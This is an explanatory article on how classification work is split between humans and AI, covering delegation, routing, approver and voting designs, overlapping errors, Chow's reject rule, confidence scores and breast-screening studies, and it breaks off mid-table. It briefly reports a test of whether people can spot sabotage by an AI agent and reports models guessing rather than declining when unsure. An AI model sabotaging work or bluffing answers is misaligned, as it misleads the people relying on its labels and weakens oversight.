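# Dividing classification work between humans and AI: the main designs, their oversight and their errors

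## Seven ways to share a classification task

Classification means giving each item in a collection one label from a fixed list. A radiologist marks a scan as cancer or no cancer, and a content moderator marks a post as allowed or forbidden. AI systems can do the same work, so an organisation with thousands of items must decide which ones a person will label, which ones the AI will label, and whether anyone will review the labels. A design is a fixed set of rules for who labels each item, who assigns the item to that labeller, and who can overturn the label.

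Most people know the mixed designs under one phrase, "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition, in which human input enters the process "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. The phrase covers both a person who must approve every label and a person who glances at a dashboard once a week. The image of a loop comes from remotely controlled machines, where information runs from sensors to an operator and instructions run back. Classification usually has no such return path, because marking a statement false does nothing to whoever made it. Researchers have no common vocabulary to replace the phrase, according to *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions.

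### The basic terms, on a stream of statements

Suppose a fact-checking service receives 1,000 statements a day and has to mark each one true or false. Each statement is a case, and "true" or "false" is its label. The ground truth is the correct label, which the service uses to count its errors. In practice, the service uses the verdict of a slower, more careful process as the ground truth, such as three experts spending a day on each statement, and that verdict can be wrong.

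If 700 of the 1,000 statements are in fact true, the base rate of true statements is 70%. A decider that stamps "true" on everything will then be right 70% of the time and catch no falsehood at all, which is why the two kinds of error need separate counts. Take "true" as the positive label. A false positive is then a false statement marked true, and a false negative is a true statement marked false. The decider with the stamp commits 300 false positives and no false negatives. (Which label counts as positive is a convention. In cancer screening it is cancer.)

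Confidence is a number that a decider attaches to a label as its estimated chance of being right. It can be judged on calibration and, separately, on discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so 80% of the labels given at 80% should be right. Discrimination is how well the number separates right labels from wrong ones, whatever the scale. If an AI labels 900 of the 1,000 statements correctly and reports 90% confidence on every one, its calibration is perfect, but the number is useless for finding the 100 mistakes. If it instead reports 99% on each correct label and 98% on each wrong one, its calibration is very poor, because every label at 98% is wrong. But a service that sends the 98% cases to a person will then send all the errors and nothing else.

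Papers sometimes conflate calibration with discrimination. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of people and AI rating factual accuracy, calls for a "well calibrated" AI rater but describes this as one whose accuracy rises with its confidence, which is closer to discrimination.

Now add a human checker who labels the same 1,000 statements and gets 850 right. The two sets of labels might overlap like this:

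| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 800 | 50 |
| Human wrong | 100 | 50 |

Complementarity means that the human and AI together do better than the better of the two alone, so here the pair must beat the AI's 900 correct labels. The room for improvement is the 50 statements that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong. Their share of all cases, 5%, is the opportunity. If the pair always chose the correct label when at least one party was right, it would reach 950, or 95%, which is the oracle ceiling. No rule that merely picks between the two labels can do better, because both are wrong on the remaining 50 statements.

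*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) gives two conditions for complementarity. The human and the AI must make some errors that do not overlap, and the method of combining them must exploit that difference. The table shows why both matter. If all 100 of the AI's errors fell among the human's 150, the opportunity would be zero, and choosing between their labels could not beat using the AI's every time. With the overlap shown, the service could gain the 50 statements that the AI gets wrong and the human gets right, but somebody still has to find them without knowing the ground truth.

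The four numbers are also less reliable than they look. The human's 850 was measured without AI help, and the same person may do better or worse after seeing the AI's answer. The paper criticizes much research on learning to defer, in which a model learns which cases to pass to a person, for treating the person's skill as fixed when both assistance and practice change it.

### Four questions

Four questions are enough to tell the main designs apart: who sees the case first, who assigns it to the party that will label it, who can overturn the label, and what each party sees of the other's view. Wilson and colleagues ask similar questions about any system said to have human oversight. They ask whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human's contribution, whether the machine acts unless somebody halts it, what people can see, and when they can intervene.

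The service can assign the whole stream of statements to humans alone or to AI alone, or it can vary the assignment from one statement to the next. If the assignment varies, the AI can read every statement first, keep those on which its confidence is high and hand the rest to a person. Alternatively, a person can read first and hand some statements to the AI. Handing a single case to the other party is called delegation, though some papers call it deferral or referral. The remaining option is for a router, a rule or model separate from the final decider, to assign each statement. A crude router might send all statements about sports results to the AI and all statements about living people to a human.

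In each of these designs, one party decides the label for a given statement and nobody reviews it. Two more designs allow a second party to overturn a label. In an approver model, one party proposes a label and an approver accepts or rejects it. With independent judgements, both parties label every statement without seeing each other's answers. The label stands if they agree, and a tie-breaker decides if they don't.

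An approver model and a pair of independent judgements can use the same two parties on the same statements, but they differ in what the parties see before judging. If a checker marks a statement false before learning that the AI did too, the service has two readings of the evidence. If the checker saw the AI's answer first, agreement may only reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these two orders AI-first, where the person sees the recommendation and then decides whether to accept it, and human-first, where the person makes a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation.

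A party's information also limits how well it can delegate. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) models a human who either acts on a case herself or hands it to a machine, and who must make the same choice for all cases that look alike to her. For example, a checker who can't read Finnish must treat every statement that rests on a Finnish source the same way, even if the AI handles half of them well and half badly.

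| Design | Who sees the case first | Who assigns it | Who can overturn the label | What each party sees of the other's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | A human | Nobody; every case goes to humans | No AI; at most another human | Nothing |
| AI alone | The AI | Nobody; every case goes to the AI | Nobody | Nothing |
| AI decides first, hands over uncertain cases | The AI | The AI, by its confidence | Nobody, for labels the AI keeps | The human may see the AI's label and confidence, or only the case |
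| Human decides first, hands over cases | A human | The human | Nobody, for labels the human keeps | The human may know the AI's past record, but not its label on this case |
| Routed team | The router | The router | Nobody | Usually nothing; the router may use the AI's confidence |
| Approver model | The proposer, human or AI | Nobody; every case goes from proposer to approver | The approver | The approver sees the proposed label and perhaps the reasons |
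| Independent judgements with a tie-breaker | Both, separately | Nobody at first; disagreement sends the case to the tie-breaker | The tie-breaker, on disagreements only | Nothing until both have answered |

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts medical decision support into five protocols. In foreclosure humans decide alone, and in replacement the AI does. Traditional support shows the AI's advice alongside the case, so the doctor acts as approver of the AI's proposal. In the simple form of inhibition that the paper studies, the doctor commits to an answer, sees the AI's advice and then finalises the answer, so one person both proposes and approves. Displacement uses two independent judgements and a human tie-breaker: the AI is hidden from the first doctor, and if the two disagree, the AI prompts a second doctor for a judgement and the majority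 decides.

Their scheme makes more distinctions than the table about when a person sees the AI's advice, but fewer about how cases are assigned. It has no separate protocol for a router or for a human who hands cases over, and it classes an AI that declines to answer under inhibition.

### Systems that combine two designs

Most working systems can combine designs from more than one row. The fact-checking service could let the AI label the statements on which it is confident, pass the rest to a human checker, and show the checker the AI's evidence on each one. *Human-AI Complementarity* studies this kind of system, which combines handover by confidence with assistance for the human rater. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats the two parts as separate methods. The first gives human raters AI assistance, such as a written critique of the item.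 The second, which it calls hybridisation, combines labels from human and AI raters.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, discuss a more elaborate mixture from medicine, proposed by Dai and Singh, in which a patient's risk determines the AI's role. For low-risk patients, the AI is a gatekeeper that screens first and passes some people on. For high-risk patients, it gives a second opinion after a specialist has judged the case. For some patients in between, humans work alone. Sorting patients by risk is routing, but each branch then divides the work differently. On the high-risk branch, the term "second opinion" doesn't settle whether the AI is an approver that can overturn the specialist's label or an adviser that the specialist can ignore. The four questions therefore need separate answers for each branch.

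### Single cases and whole tasks

Much of the literature on dividing work between people and machines is about whole tasks, such as whether an AI should check facts at all, rather than individual items, such as which of today's statements it should check. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, presented survey participants with 100 tasks and offered four degrees of delegation for each task as a whole: the human does everything, the human leads and the AI assists, the AI leads and the human assists, or the AI does everything. They call the second "machine in the loop" and reserve "human in the loop" for the third.

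Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *HAAS*, go down to subtasks and make the choice computable. They score each subtask from 0 to 1 on repetitiveness (r), technical depth (t), creativity (c), ambiguity (a) and human interaction (h), and combine the scores into an "AI affinity":

w₁r + w₂t + w₃(1 − c) + w₄(1 − a) + w₅(1 − h)

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. There are five working modes, ranging from human-only to autonomous. A layer of rules then removes the modes that the organisation forbids, and a learning algorithm chooses from the rest.

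Suppose the fact-checking service scores "judge whether a statement is true" at r = 0.8, t = 0.5, c = 0.2, a = 0.4 and h = 0.1. With equal weights the affinity is 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72, which leans towards the AI. This score covers the whole task, so it is the same for "Paris is the capital of France" as for "the minister's reform cut unemployment by two points". It can help the service decide whether to bring in an AI, but the service needs a rule applied case by case to pick out the 50 statements that the human would get right and the AI wrong.

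### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

Allocating whole functions has the longer history. In 1950 a group of ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University began to plan research for American air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), lists six things that people then did better than machines: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term store, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. It lists five that machines did better: responding quickly and powerfully, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once. The group added that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. That caution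 was justified, since a modern classifier perceives patterns and infers rules from examples, both of which the report listed as human strengths. Henneman and colleagues also thought people were poor monitors of machines and suggested that machines should in general monitor people, which in the table's terms is an approver model with the machine as approver.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes earlier practice as a binary choice between human and machine, and explores intermediate levels of automation meant to keep the operator involved. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates the level of automation from the type of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Under this model, the fact-checking service could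 fully automate the search for sources, partly automate weighing them, and leave the choice of label to a person.

Even a separate level of automation for each function doesn't fully describe how people and AI share a task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), on what people want from AI agents, separates how much of a task the AI performs from how involved the human stays, who directs the work and who keeps authority over consequential actions. One participant wanted an AI to act autonomously but still wanted to approve major changes, and that arrangement has no single place on a scale from manual to automatic. The same is true of a service whose AI labels 900 statements by itself and hands 100 to people, because label selection is fully automatic for the 900 and human for the rest.

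## Humans alone and AI alone

Humans alone and AI alone are the baselines that every shared design has to beat, so each should be measured at its best. For example, if a fact-checking service would normally pay two people to read each statement, the human baseline should be two people rather than one hurried checker.

### Noise, rare cases and wandering attention

Breast screening provides some of the best data on human labelling, because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram and each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed the decisions on 401,682 women screened at 22 English centres between 2012 and 2014. Neither reader knew the other's decision. The readers agreed on 96% of the women, but mostly because most mammograms are plainly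 normal. They both wanted to recall 12,667 women and disagreed about another 14,262.

Differences in how readily readers recall women for further tests only partly explain their disagreement. Pairs in which both readers had high recall rates agreed least, apparently because each reader recalled different extra women.

Screening is also difficult because cancer is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that started this line of research, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% and observers' miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

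Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that most studies attribute the effect to a shift in the decision threshold, not a loss of ability. A checker who meets one false statement in a hundred starts to demand stronger evidence before marking anything false. She then misses more falsehoods and raises fewer false alarms, although she can tell true from false as well as before. Telling her after each case whether she was right can worsen the effect, because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Short bursts in which targets are frequent, with feedback only during the bursts, have made observers more willing to report a target afterwards.

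*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses to lapses in attention. The study tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If this explanation is right, shorter sessions might help more than adjusting people's expectations of how often targets appear, and fatigue on a long shift would presumably lead to more misses. Expectations and mind wandering could easily both contribute. Either way, a person's miss rate depends on the mix of cases she sees, so a design that changes the mix also changes how well she labels.

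### Second readers, arbiters and votes

The usual remedy is to collect more judgements. In the data from Quinn and colleagues, doctors found cancer in 6,856 women at that screen, before the next one or at the next one. The first reader flagged 51% of these women. The second reader flagged another 418, so at least one reader flagged 57%. Some of the other 43% may have had nothing visible yet. The second reading required 401,682 additional readings, or about 960 for each additional woman with cancer who was flagged. The second readers also flagged 5,948 women without cancer whom the first readers had not flagged. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* calls the doubled workload a growing problem because experienced readers are becoming scarce.

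In the English programme, disagreements between the two readers went to arbitration, and as a result the pair recalled fewer women than either reader would have alone. Among women who came for their first screening, first readers wanted to recall 9.6% and second readers 8.9%, but the final figure was 7.5%. Assuming that every recall both readers agreed on went ahead, the arbiters upheld about 3,300 of the 14,262 disputed recalls.

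However, "double reading" covers a range of practices. Of the five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, three sent only disagreements to arbitration and two sent every proposed recall. In four of the five, the readers could see each other's decisions, so the second reading was not independent. Arbitration can also take a lot of staff time. The screening service in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* held a consensus meeting of two readers and a programme director, so one suspicious case needed three specialists.

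A majority vote needs no arbiter, but it needs at least three labels per case. If three checkers are each right 65% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 72% of the time, seven points more than a single checker. Adding two more checkers raises accuracy to 76%, a further gain of less than five points.

Real committees gain less from voting when their members make the same mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected several answers to each of 952 difficult test questions. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time, and the majority vote of up to three people was right 49.9% of the time. Voting raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points on questions about long documents, but it made no difference on one set of deception questions. On another set, which tests whether people can spot sabotage by an AI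 agent, the majority did slightly worse than an individual.

A comparison can also mislead when the groups have different numbers of people answering each question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports that one set of factual questions had about seven answers per question from people without AI help, but only about three from people with it. The larger panel's vote was more accurate, and this alone made AI assistance look harmful for a while. A published figure for "human accuracy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people labelled each item.

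### One flaw on every similar case

An AI can label far more cases than any committee. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial system, on 117,709 examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. The trial that supplied the English data required its readers to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. At that minimum rate, one reader would need more than 23 years to examine the Norwegian set once. This capacity does not settle whether the law lets an AI decide alone.

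A fixed image classifier returns the same score whenever it receives the same image. Language models may not, because they normally generate answers with some randomness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. One task was to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. The five best models were right on a single try 96% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and across the variants in a family.

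Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so neither figure measures the error rate on simple questions in general. The gap between the two figures matters more than either figure to a service that plans to use AI alone. A model that passes 97% of a test may still fail a question it got right when that question is reworded or asked again, so its score can overstate how many kinds of question it answers reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text.

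The same five models solved every family at least once, so their failures were intermittent. A service can often correct such errors by asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Repetition does not correct errors that a model makes every time, and there are many of these. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, all eight models failed 461 of 2,876 items (16%) in all three runs. That count was made before GPT-6 Astra was added to the test.

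If the fact-checking AI reads "rose by two percentage points" as "rose by 2%", it will keep misjudging statements with that phrase until somebody notices. A hundred human checkers with the same average accuracy would make different mistakes, and some would read the phrase correctly.

Adding a second AI may not help much, because models from different companies tend to fail on the same cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and a common architecture as causes. Some of the questions may have leaked into the training data, which would also make the models look alike. On safety-related questions, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found a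 correlation of 0.60 between two models' errors and 0.41 between human and model errors.

Researchers call this uniformity algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the first formal account, in 2021. In their model, each decision-maker may benefit from adopting the same good scoring rule, but the group can end up worse off than if it had used noisier evaluators who err independently.

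### The joint table of outcomes

As with the 1,000 statements earlier, the possible gain depends on how the two sets of labels overlap. To measure the overlap, the service needs both parties' labels on the same cases, along with the ground truth, for instance from an audit sample. Suppose 100 statements come out like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 55 | 10 |
| Human wrong | 20 | 15 |

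The AI is right on 75 statements and the human on 65. A perfect choice between their two labels would reach 85% accuracy, the oracle ceiling. It would add the 10 statements that only the human got right to the AI's total, or the 20 that only the AI got right to the human's. The gain over the better party is therefore always the smaller of these two numbers, here 10 statements.

Even this gain is hard to achieve. With only two possible labels, the parties disagree on exactly the 30 statements that only one of them labels correctly. A service that tossed a coin for each of these would get 15 right on average, for an overall accuracy of 70%, which is lower than the AI's alone. To beat the AI, it must choose correctly on more than 20 of the 30. On the 15 statements in the last cell, the parties agree on the wrong label, so their answers don't reveal the error.

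Combining two equally accurate deciders can improve accuracy a lot or not at all. The next table shows both extremes for a pair in which each decider is right on 70 cases in 100, followed by some measured results.

| Cases | Both right | Only AI right | Only human right | Both wrong | Better party alone | Oracle ceiling | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements, the example above | 55 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 75 | 85 | 10 |
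| 100 cases, identical errors | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 100 cases, no error in common | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 89 management pitches | 24 | 32 | 13 | 20 | 56 | 69 | 13 |
| 937 Norwegian cancers, older AI version | 642 | 90 | 95 | 110 | 737 | 827 | 90 |
| 937 Norwegian cancers, newer AI version | 689 | 89 | 48 | 111 | 778 | 826 | 48 |

The pitches come from *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), which compared a pair of fine-tuned models with the majority vote of 48 experts. The experts were right on 37 of the 89 pitches and the AI on 56. But 13 of the experts' 37 were pitches that the AI got wrong, so a party that is much less accurate overall can still have something to add.

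The Norwegian rows are calculated from Larsen and colleagues' counts, treating a score of 10, the highest-risk category, as a flag from the AI. "Human" here means the whole routine of two readers and a consensus meeting, and a cancer diagnosed within two years of a clear screening result counts as a human miss. The older version of the AI flagged 732 of the cancers and the humans found 737. Combining the two could have found up to 90 more than the humans alone. The newer version flagged 46 more cancers than the older one, but nearly all of the improvement was on cancers that the humans also found. The ceiling therefore stayed about the same, and the possible gain over the better of the two, now the AI, fell by almost half.

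Those two rows contain only women with cancer, so the programme could easily reach the ceiling there by recalling every woman whom either party flags. But it would then recall many healthy women too. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 12,605 examinations, and nearly 11,000 of these were of women whom the programme did not recall and who had no cancer diagnosis in the following two years. To account for both kinds of error, a service needs one joint table for the positives and another for the negatives.

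### Why overlapping errors shrink the gain

In the example of 100 statements, the AI is wrong on 25. Each of those that the human also gets wrong is one fewer that she could rescue. If her errors were independent of the AI's, both would be wrong on 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75% of statements, but the table has 15%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* calls the difference, here 6.25 points, the excess joint error, and shows that it comes straight off the opportunity:

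opportunity = P(human right) × P(AI wrong) − excess joint error

With the numbers above, that is 0.65 × 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.10. If the errors were independent, the ceiling would be 91.25% instead of 85%. With the two accuracies still at 75% and 65%, the ceiling could range from 75%, if the human were right only on cases the AI also got right, to 100%, if they were never both wrong.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result for numerical estimates. Even a person who perfectly combines the AI's signal with her own knowledge gains less from the signal when the two overlap more or when she is already more expert.

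Some overlap in errors arises without any shared flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more than chance predicts simply because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. If half of all cases are easy, with a 5% error rate for each party, and half are hard, with a 45% error rate, each party is wrong on 25% of cases overall. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on 10.25% of cases, well above the 6.25% that the overall rates suggest. The overlap lowers the ceiling by the same amount whatever its cause, but the remedy differs. Switching to another company's model might avoid a flaw that came from the first company's training data, but it wouldn't make a blurred scan any clearer.

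Even when people and AI have different strengths, that doesn't prove that dividing the work between them would help much. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, people scored 87% on questions about relative position but 71% on questions about distance thresholds. GPT-6 Astra dropped less, from 94% to 86%, and scored higher than people on both kinds of question. People and models also answered different subsets of the questions, so these results can't be used to count how often both were right, only one was, or neither was.

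A better opportunity for improvement arises when one party has something the other lacks. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes differences in information from differences in capability. In its house-price experiment, people saw a photograph of each property while the AI had only a table of data, and with that advantage the people and the AI together outperformed either alone. The paper also allows for gains that arise only through interaction, which the oracle ceiling doesn't count. A checker who reads a source the AI found and notices that it is out of date may reach a correct label that neither the checker nor the AI had given before.

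## The AI decides first and hands over uncertain cases

The AI's own confidence is the simplest guide to which cases it will get wrong and a person will get right. The AI gives every statement a label and a confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold that the service set beforehand, say 90%, the AI's label stands and no person looks at the statement. Otherwise, the statement goes to a human checker, whose label is final. Machine-learning researchers call this a reject option or selective classification.

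This design saves labour whenever the AI labels some cases without human review. It is more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI's errors are concentrated among its low-confidence labels and the checker is more accurate than the AI on those cases.

### Chow's rule for setting the threshold

C. K. Chow derived the best threshold in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). In his model a machine either labels a pattern or rejects it. A correct label costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs a fixed amount t. If the label has probability p of being right, keeping the case costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should keep it when

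1 − p < t

The AI keeps every case where its confidence is above 1 − t. Among all rules that reject the same share of cases, this one makes the fewest errors.

When a person labels the rejected cases, t has two parts. One is h, the chance that she gets the case wrong. The other is c, the cost of asking her, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. The rule becomes

keep the case if 1 − p < h + c

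Suppose a checker costs €2 per statement and the service puts the harm of a wrong label at €40, so c is 2/40, or 0.05. If she is wrong on 5% of statements, the AI should keep every statement on which its own chance of error is below 10%, a threshold of 90%. If her time were free, the threshold would rise to 95%. If she still cost €2 but were wrong on 25% of statements, it would fall to 70%, because handing statements to her would prevent fewer errors.

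Strictly, each case has its own h. A statement that is hard for the AI is often hard for the checker too, and a single threshold on the AI's confidence doesn't account for this.

The rule also changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms, and the effort of each reading counts as 0.02 false alarms. A radiologist misses 30% of cancers and wrongly recalls 3% of healthy women, whatever the AI's score. If a mammogram shows cancer with probability q, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 100q for clearing it unread and 30q + 0.03(1 − q) + 0.02 for having the radiologist read it. Clearing it has the lower loss when q is below about 7 in 10,000. Recalling the woman without a reading has an expected loss of 1 − q, which is lower than the loss from a reading when q is above about 3%. There are now two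 thresholds, and the radiologist reads the mammograms between them.

### Coverage, and a worked example

Coverage is the share of cases that the AI keeps. Suppose the fact-checking AI is confident on 80% of its statements and unsure on the other 20%, with these accuracies:

| Statements | Share | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 80% | 98% | 95% |
| AI unsure | 20% | 60% | 75% |

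The AI alone is right on 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60% = 90.4% of statements. Humans alone are right on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91.0%. If the AI labels the first group and hands the second to humans, together they are right on 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 75% = 93.4%, and the humans label only a fifth of the statements.

Delegation scores 3.0 points higher than the AI alone, entirely because the checkers are 15 points better on the unsure group. Its 2.4-point gain over humans alone comes entirely from the confident group, where the AI is 3 points better. The gain over the AI alone is fragile, because if the checkers were right on only 55% of the hard statements, delegation would score 89.4%, which is less than the AI scores alone.

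To choose a threshold, a service needs to know how errors change with coverage. It takes statements whose correct labels it already knows, sorts them from the AI's most confident label to its least, and counts the errors at each possible threshold. The next table splits the two groups above, 1,000 statements in all, into four bands. The figures are invented and add up to the same totals as before.

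| Coverage | AI errors among the statements it keeps | Error rate among those | Human errors on the rest | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – | 90 | 90 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.5% | 78 | 80 |
| 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 50 | 66 |
| 90% | 46 | 5.1% | 30 | 76 |
| 100% | 96 | 9.6% | 0 | 96 |

The third column is the usual curve of error against coverage. It rises throughout because the AI's labels get worse on average as it keeps more cases, which is expected if its confidence is informative. A flat curve would mean that the confidence is useless for picking out errors. But the service should care about the last column, which falls and then rises, and is lowest here at 80% coverage.

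Labour costs can raise the best coverage. Lowering coverage from 90% to 80% takes 100 more human labels and removes 10 errors. Under Chow's rule, that is worth doing only if c, the cost of a human label relative to the cost of an error, is below 0.1.

### Errors that no person sees

At 80% coverage, 66 errors remain. The checkers make 50 of them, on statements that were hard for everybody. The other 16, or 1.6% of all cases, are statements the AI labelled wrongly with high confidence, and no person looks at them.

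The service could raise the threshold until the AI keeps only 40% of the statements. This would leave 2 unseen errors, but the total would climb from 66 to 80, because the checkers would make 28 mistakes on the extra statements where the AI had made 14. The higher threshold could still be the right choice if the AI's confident errors did more damage than human ones, for instance because they all fell on one topic. The AI that misreads "two percentage points" as "2%" does so with full confidence, so no threshold will separate those statements from the ones it reads correctly. The service can find such errors only by relabelling some of the kept statements, and it would expect to find two in a random audit sample of 100.

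The 75% figure for the checker's accuracy should also come from the cases that the AI hands over to her, because these are more difficult on average than the full set and probably include a different share of false statements.

### Where the confidence comes from

An image classifier's ordinary output includes a score, but a service that uses a language model to answer in text has to obtain one another way.

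The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model a question such as "True or false, and how sure are you, from 0 to 100%?" This works with any model, but the scores can be coarse. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that 2023 models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. If a model gives 600 of 1,000 statements a score of 95%, no threshold can separate those 600 into answers to accept and answers to hand over to a human.

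A service can instead ask the model the same question ten times and use the share of matching answers as the confidence, so nine answers of "false" give 90%. This multiplies the computing bill by ten, and it measures consistency, which is only a stand-in for accuracy. Mistakes that the model makes intermittently get low confidence, but a mistake that it makes every time gets 100%.

The remaining source is the model's internal probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every word it might write next. If it puts 72% on "true", 8% on "false" and the rest on other words, the service can rescale the two to 90% and 10%. Not every company discloses these probabilities. They are also less useful when a model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning has usually determined the label by the time the model writes it. The label can then have a probability near 100% even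 if the reasoning was shaky and another run might have produced a different label.

Models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

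If two models each fail to answer 100 questions in 1,000 correctly, one with a rate of 59% gives 59 wrong answers and declines 41 times, while one with a rate of 4% gives 4 wrong answers and declines 96 times. A service that handed over only the questions the model declined would miss 59 errors with the first model and 4 with the second. The rate has to be read alongside accuracy, just as error has to be read alongside coverage, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect zero. The questions test recall of facts, so a service would still need to measure its own model on its own statements.

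### Why recalibration leaves the ranking alone

If an AI reports 95% confidence on statements where it is right 85% of the time, and 90% where it is right 75% of the time, the service can use past data to find the actual accuracy at each level and replace 95% with 85% and 90% with 75%. This is called recalibration, and it matters for Chow's rule, which needs p to be a real probability. With a threshold of 80%, the AI would decide all of these statements before recalibration. Afterwards, the service would hand over the second group, where the AI is right only 75% of the time.

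But the correction leaves the statements in the same order, as does any correction that keeps higher scores higher. The 200 least confident statements are therefore the same 200, and the curve of error against coverage does not move. Recalibration helps a service choose a point on the curve, but improving the curve itself requires better discrimination.

To reorder the cases, the service needs information that the original confidence score lacked, such as how much the answers vary over repeated runs. It can also recalibrate separately for different kinds of case. If a reported 90% means 95% accuracy on English sources and 70% on Finnish ones, separate corrections will move the Finnish statements down the list past some English ones. A router trained on both the AI's and the human's records also learns where the human is strong.

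### Forerunners in medicine

In mammography, Leibig and colleagues tested a version called decision referral on past examinations. They used the AI's label when the AI was confident that an examination was normal or highly suspicious, and a radiologist's decision for the rest. The dataset contained 1,193,197 mammography studies, according to Health Imaging. The combination did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone.

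CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) presented in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, includes the human error rate that Chow's rule requires. It uses past cases with an AI score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis to estimate the score ranges where the clinician is likely to do better than the AI. It then sends new cases in those ranges to the clinician. On British screening data, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading and arbitration, without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

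Both results come from simulations on old data. If the AI flagged a woman whom the original radiologists had cleared, nobody called her back at the time, so researchers often can't tell whether the AI was right. A simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they did before. Two large studies have since used AI scores in live screening, but in both, a radiologist still read every case.

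### PRAIM and MASAI

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women. MASAI is a Swedish randomised trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives its detection and workload results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives its interval cancer results. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

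| | PRAIM (Germany) | MASAI (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|
| Who got AI support | Radiologists chose, examination by examination | Random assignment |
| Women analysed, with AI / without | 260,739 / 201,079 | 53,043 / 52,872 |
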